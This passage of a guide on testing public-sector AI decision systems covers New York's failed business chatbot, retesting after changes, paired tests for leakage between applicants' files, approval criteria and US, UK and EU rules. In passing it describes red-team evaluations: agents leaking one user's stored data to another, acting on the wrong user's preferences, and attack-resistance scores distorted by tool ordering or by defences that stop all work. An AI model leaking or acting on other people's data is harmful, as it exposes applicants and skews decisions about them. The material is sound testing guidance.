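New York City skipped most of these stages. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) announced the city's business chatbot as a pilot, but the public could already use it. Two newsrooms tested it the following year. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) recounts that it told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also failed to give the correct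 minimum wage.

The city left the chatbot online and worked on the errors. According to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city also gave more prominence to warnings that the chatbot was a "beta product" and that users should double-check its answers. In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot from business questions to government services in general.

The Comptroller's auditors found the system was still inconsistent. They asked about business trash disposal, and it replied that it had no information. When they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer. The city's technology office responded that generative AI may not always be consistent. The office's report for August 2025 had recorded no inconsistent responses.

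The office also claimed an accuracy of over 95%. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked, and calculated that using questions asked would have given weekly rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. Of 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 gave a negative rating. The office calculated this as about 2% of all responses, while the auditors calculated it as 71% of ratings. Neither figure measures the error rate, because people who rate answers may differ from those who don't. The city could have measured the error rate by having experts check a random sample of answers.

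It isn't clear how thoroughly the city tested the chatbot before releasing it. The office said it already did adversarial testing, but it gave the auditors only a one-page summary of the 2023 tests. The auditors couldn't tell from the summary whether anyone had tested for inconsistent answers.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its beta test had ended. The test had lasted more than two years, and the office had told the auditors it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. A pilot needs an end date and a stop condition so that it doesn't become a permanent release still labelled as a test.

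### Retesting after a change

A system that has reached wider release may have to go back to an earlier stage when something changes.

| Change | What to do first | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions or stored documents | Rerun the test set, including cases from adversarial probing | Invented cases and a short shadow run |
| The written rule | Update the program and the metamorphic relations | Invented cases and a shadow run under the new rule |
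| The model | Measure rerun disagreement again | Invented cases, adversarial probing and a full shadow run |
| The vendor | Check the approval for sensitive data again | Every stage |

After a rule change, the tester can't check the system's answers against old decisions, because officials made them under the old rule. A small correction can also cause new errors elsewhere. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a useful safeguard, which is to judge the chatbot on six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and reliability, and aim for each change to improve at least one without making any of the others worse.

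Providers don't always announce changes to a model, so the council should also test on a schedule. A program can generate 300 new families every week. A system that normally fails 0.3% of families will fail five or more of the 300 by chance in only about one week in 400, so five failures would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

Changing vendors affects recommendations as well as error rates. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, gave commercial models the same instructions and scoring guide for analysing policies. The models had to weigh five aspects of each policy: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. The researchers developed the method on 91 policies, then tested it on 883 more documents about AI governance.

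One document was an American rule on which countries could buy advanced AI chips. When the researchers simply asked what it was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described it as a national security policy. When given the detailed guide, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. Across the study, Grok tended to put more than 70% of its weight on a single aspect, and more than 80% in over a third of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several goals.

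These differences don't show which model was right, since a policy may really have one main purpose. Carvão and colleagues caution that they can't identify the cause, which could include training, product design and chance variation between runs. They also note that an update could change the pattern. But an official who switched from Claude to Grok might stop hearing about a policy's safeguards without noticing. The researchers recommend that agencies record the model, version and prompts they use, and test how models behave before buying them.

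The council can compare the old and new systems on the student question by giving both the same 20 briefings, several times each. Officials then record each memo's action, conditions and reasons without knowing which system wrote it. If the old system usually mentions the effect on part-time students and the new one rarely does, the officials should decide whether that effect matters. If it does, they can add it to the standing instructions and run the comparison again.

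## Deciding whether the system may handle sensitive data

Before the shadow run, the council has to decide whether its system may read real applicants' files. The system's answers won't affect anyone's grant during the run, but a leak from those files can still harm people. Good consistency results don't settle this question, because a system could decide every application correctly and still copy one applicant's diagnosis into a letter to another. Consistency also needs its own test, since a system might refuse an applicant on Tuesday after approving them on Monday, even if it never leaks anything.

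A US federal agency can complete the AI checks required by the Office of Management and Budget and still lack permission to put personal records in the system. The office's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires a named official to accept the risks of each important use of AI, but this doesn't replace the security authorisation that agencies need for their information systems. The memo's definition of risks from AI also leaves out risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that goes into a model.

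Consistency testing can inform the decision about sensitive data by showing whether one person's records affect another person's result and whether the system needs all the data it receives.

### One person's records must not affect another's result

In computer security, *non-interference* means that certain inputs do not affect certain outputs. For the hardship grant, an applicant's result may depend on the rule and her own file, but not on anyone else's. A system can break this requirement if it remembers earlier cases or searches a store of many people's documents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, who traced leaks between users to searches that returned another user's entries.

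Telling a model to give other people's information less weight doesn't reliably stop it from acting on that information. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), AI agents could see the stored preferences of several users. The prompt labelled each preference with its owner and instructed the agents to prioritise the current user's preferences. Some agents still acted on the wrong person's. In coding tasks, for example, they adopted another user's naming convention and broke the current user's rule.

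The tester can test for interference by inventing two applicants with almost the same name, since a search is likely to confuse them. In the table, Maria Lopes is applying for the grant and Maria Lopez is a different person. Both have an income of 1,400, and neither has recently been homeless.

| Change | Lopes's savings | Lopez's savings | Required decision for Lopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 5,000 | 4,000 | Approve |
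| Lopez becomes richer | 5,000 | 40,000 | Approve |
| Lopez's file disappears | 5,000 | No file | Approve |
| Lopes becomes richer | 7,000 | 4,000 | Refuse |

The last row catches a system that approves everybody, which would pass the other three rows. The tester should also run the reverse test, in which Lopes has too much in savings and Lopez doesn't.

The tester checks for disclosure separately by adding a distinctive invented detail to Lopez's file, such as a debt of 312 to a dentist, and searching Lopes's decision letter for it. A separate check is needed because the letter could mention the debt even if the decision is right, and the decision could change even if the letter reveals nothing.

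Because the system's answers vary between runs, one changed decision doesn't prove interference. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, define non-interference for such systems by comparing probabilities. Applied to Lopes, their definition requires

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{Lopez has } 4{,}000) = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{Lopez has } 40{,}000)$$

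Suppose the system approves Lopes in all 20 runs when Lopez has 4,000 in savings, but in only 15 of 20 when Lopez has 40,000. If Lopez's savings made no difference, the chance that all five refusals would fall in the second group is about 2%. That is low enough to justify running this pair many more times.

The tester has to compare results applicant by applicant, because totals can hide interference. Bounite and Iklassov tested whether AI agents resisted attacks, varying only a random setting that determined the order in which the test program listed the agents' tools. This changed up to 17% of an agent's individual results, but the overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most five percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Similarly, if confusion between files causes ten wrong approvals and ten wrong refusals, the council's approval rate will stay the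 same.

Even a test with no failures gives limited assurance. By the 3/*n* rule, the tester would need about 30,000 independent pairs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

Preventing the system from reaching other people's files at all is safer. In experiments with invented users by Mudgal and colleagues, any one of three measures could block the leaks: storing each user's entries separately, filtering searches by owner, or checking who owned the results before they reached the model. The council can have ordinary software open only one applicant's file per session, then use the paired tests to check that the separation works.

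### Removing details that the rule ignores

An applicant's file may include her diagnosis, her nationality and the name of her child's school, none of which affects the hardship grant. If the tester removes one of these details, the decision must stay the same. This is the reverse of the earlier test, which added a sentence about a cat. If the system makes the same decisions without the diagnosis, the council has no reason to send it to the supplier, and withholding it removes the risk that the supplier will leak it.

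| File | Required result |
|---|---|
| Income 1,400, savings 5,000, treatment for depression | Approve |
| Income 1,400, savings 5,000 | Approve |
| Income 1,400, savings 7,000, treatment for depression | Refuse |
| Income 1,400, savings 7,000 | Refuse |
| Income 1,400, treatment for depression, savings left blank | Ask for the savings figure |

The last row checks that the system notices when a detail it does need is missing. None of these applicants has recently been homeless.

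The tester must not remove a relevant fact along with the irrelevant one. For example, deleting "I have been depressed since I lost my flat last week" to hide the depression would also remove evidence of recent homelessness. The system may also treat a blacked-out line as a sign that the applicant is hiding something, so it's better to write a version in which the detail never appeared. If the council lets officers waive the savings limit for exceptional hardship, an illness may be relevant to anyone who needs a waiver, so the tester should leave those applicants out of this test.

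Removing a document also moves the ones after it, and order alone can change a model's decision. Bounite and Iklassov had seven models decide whether to allow 98 actions proposed by AI agents, then gave them the same evidence in a different order. Six changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the most stable, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. The tester should therefore measure the effect of reordering before attributing a changed decision to the missing detail.

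The researchers also asked each model three times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and accepted a decision only if all three answers agreed. This reduced the rate of contradictory decisions about the same action from 3–47%, depending on the model, to 0–2%, but it also left 5–65% of the actions undecided. A council using this method would have to send those cases to officials and pay for three model calls per case instead of one.

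Withholding irrelevant details from a system that talks to applicants can also limit what they disclose to it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes agents that mention a user's personal attributes, which prompts the user to reveal more. The agent may then store the reply and use it later. Separating people's files doesn't prevent this, because the details the agent mentions come from the user's own file.

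### Approval criteria

The council should require a signature for each condition in the table below. A strong result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

| Condition | Evidence | Who signs | What withdraws approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency results meet every pass mark | Scorecard from the held-back test | Head of the grants service | A missed pass mark in a later test |
| Applicants' records don't affect each other's results | Paired tests, and proof that a session can open only one file | Head of testing | One confirmed case of interference |
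| Adversarial probing leaves no severe failure unrepaired | Search report, and reruns of repaired cases | Head of testing | A new severe failure |
| Data protection assessment supports the use | List of the data the system receives, the reason for each item, and removal tests | Manager responsible for the data, with the data protection officer's advice | A new purpose or a new kind of data |
| Security authorisation covers this system and this data | Attempts to break in, access controls and a plan for incidents | Head of information security | A breach, or an unapproved change |
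| Retention limits cover every copy | Deletion dates for files, prompts, outputs and logs, and a trial deletion | Records manager | Data kept past its deletion date |
| Vendor access has strict limits | Signed contract, and a list of everyone with access | Contract manager | Unauthorised access or use, or an unreported incident |
| Applicants can get human review and appeal | Trial appeals, and results of the planted-error exercise | Head of appeals | Reviewers miss too many errors, or appeals take too long |

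One senior official then accepts or rejects the remaining risk. Under M-25-21, that official must first receive comments from an independent reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system. A council can copy this arrangement. It can also approve one stage at a time, so that the appeals condition, for instance, can wait until the pilot.

The council should check whether any **security evidence** comes from tests that did not work. Bounite and Iklassov found that when the model's server rejected every request, the scoring program reported that no attack had succeeded. A leak test should record such a run as having no result. A defence may also stop attacks by stopping the system from doing anything. One defence had its largest effect on an agent that used no tools in 69% of the attacks the defence stopped. The council should therefore check that a protected system still processes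 ordinary applications.

The tester needs a record of prompts and outputs to reproduce a failure, but a prompt about a real case contains the applicant's data. The council can keep records of invented cases for as long as it uses the system, and delete records of real ones on a fixed schedule. The American National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create an official record, but that an output may become one when an agency relies on it for a decision. The council should apply the same distinction and keep any output that influenced a decision for at least as long as the applicant can appeal.

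**Vendor access** depends largely on the contract. M-25-21 tells agencies to use contract terms that protect government data from unauthorised disclosure and prevent vendors from using it to train commercial products without express permission. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal purchasing, has proposed more specific terms for language models. According to PubKGroup, these would require vendors to report incidents within 72 hours, ban training on government data, and pass the relevant duties on to subcontractors. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates the latest version to 17 June 2026. It was still a proposal on 20 July, but a council can put similar terms in its own contracts now.

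### What American rules require

M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to government programs. It presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency uses it this way to decide applications for critical federal benefits. A federal version of the hardship grant would probably count as such a benefit.

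Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the outcomes they expect in real use. Many agencies buy systems whose code and data they can't see. Under the memo, they can instead query the service and observe its outputs, which is enough access for most consistency tests. They can also give the vendor test data and collect the results, but the vendor could then tune its system to the test cases.

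Agencies must also complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the existing process and covers data quality and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. After deployment, they must monitor the system, train its operators, maintain human oversight, and give the public a way to send feedback. People affected by a decision must have access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

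An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. A limited pilot is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, if people can opt out where possible, and if the agency follows the requirements where practicable. An exempt pilot still needs a security authorisation.

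The memo gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply, and they did so unevenly. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes updates from the Department of Veterans Affairs on 90 deployed high-impact uses. The State Department's list had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

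Whether a use counts as high-impact depends partly on how officials use the output. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued guidance on applying memo M-25-21 to hiring. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM generally doesn't treat AI as the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and evaluates the reasoning. If officials approve outputs without reviewing the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

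Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but said in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. An agency can investigate this concern by planting wrong answers, as the council did in its pilot. If officials miss many of them, the agency has good reason to doubt that they are reviewing each case independently.

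The federal government is also developing shared tests. In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center will help evaluate models on USAi, GSA's platform for federal agencies to try out and adopt AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes planned guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA also promises checklists and hands-on tests in real federal work.

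These announcements describe plans, not requirements. *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA's spokesman didn't respond when FedScoop asked what the scoring guide would look like and whether GSA would publish the assessments.

### What British and European rules require

The British documents are guidance, although some of the laws they refer to are binding. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, presents a testing framework from a group of government testers. The framework is intended as a minimum baseline, "not a checklist or a rigid standard". In one example, which is close to the hardship grant, people qualify with an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. The tester should try cases that meet both limits, fail one, fail both, or fall exactly on a limit.

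The framework recommends these threshold cases for testing rule-based systems, and metamorphic testing for machine learning. For systems that generate text, it suggests human evaluation, automatic scores and adversarial prompts. A council whose language model applies a written rule should use all of these methods. Testing a major change usually ends with a recommendation to proceed, proceed with conditions or do more work, and the organisation records who approved the release.

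The UK government published its newer *AI Risk Management Toolkit* on 8 September 2026. It refers teams to the principles in the government's AI Playbook, a general guide to using AI, so the Playbook was still current then. The toolkit recommends that each department's board approve the level of AI risk the department will accept. Under the toolkit, teams should set acceptable limits for performance, seek adversarial testing by outside experts, complete a data protection impact assessment, and plan how to switch the system off. They should also consider whether people harmed by an output can challenge it.

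The toolkit scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score depends heavily on how a team describes the risk. The repaired grant system made wrong decisions for 0.3% of the invented families, so a wrong decision for any one applicant is "rare", with a likelihood of 1. But across 20,000 applications a year, at least one wrong decision is almost certain, which gives a likelihood of 5. With an impact of 3, the same fault scores 3 when described per applicant and 15 when described per year. A team should choose the description before calculating the score.

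Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. "Consistently" here means that performance should hold up over time. A system that contradicts itself at the same rate every month might meet that part of the requirement, but Article 15 also calls for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

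These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. A council in the EU that buys a grant system now will probably still be using it in December 2027, so it should ask the supplier for evidence on Article 15 before signing.

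### Whether to set a fixed threshold

None of these documents sets a numerical threshold for consistency. M-25-21 leaves the agency to judge whether performance is good enough, and Australia's standard leaves agencies to define a pass. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, and the American announcements about USAi give no figure. The British testing framework includes figures such as 90% accuracy, but only as examples, and the percentages in the British toolkit describe the likelihood and impact of risks.

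The best argument for a fixed threshold is fairness to applicants. Without one, a council might accept wrong decisions in 0.5% of cases while its neighbour accepts 3%, and people can't choose which council handles their claim. With a fixed threshold, suppliers would know what to build, and small councils would have a standard they lack the staff to develop themselves. It would also be harder to relax after a disappointing result. The American reclassifications show how much can depend on an agency's own judgement, though they may all have been justified.

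The same failure rate can cause very different amounts of harm. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for a tool that sorts general enquiries but unacceptable for one that stops people's benefits. General impact scales capture such differences badly. The UK toolkit classes a delay of more than 24 hours in access to a service as catastrophic, so an unnecessary referral that delays a grant by three days would get the highest impact score, and a wrong refusal that leaves someone homeless couldn't score any higher.

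A threshold also means little unless everyone uses the same test. Larger families are harder to pass, so a council could meet a threshold by choosing smaller families or easier variants, without improving the system.

For now, it seems better to standardise the test method before setting a common pass mark. National guidance could fix the size of a family, the kinds of variant it must contain, and the use of an upper limit instead of a raw failure rate. Each agency would then publish its own pass mark and reasons before testing. Some requirements could apply everywhere from the start, such as withdrawing approval after any confirmed case in which one person's records changed the decision about another person. Once agencies have comparable results, a government could set a maximum error rate for rule-based decisions about benefits. Open recommendations would still need separate treatment.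 The guidelines that GSA and NIST have promised would be a sensible place to define the common test.
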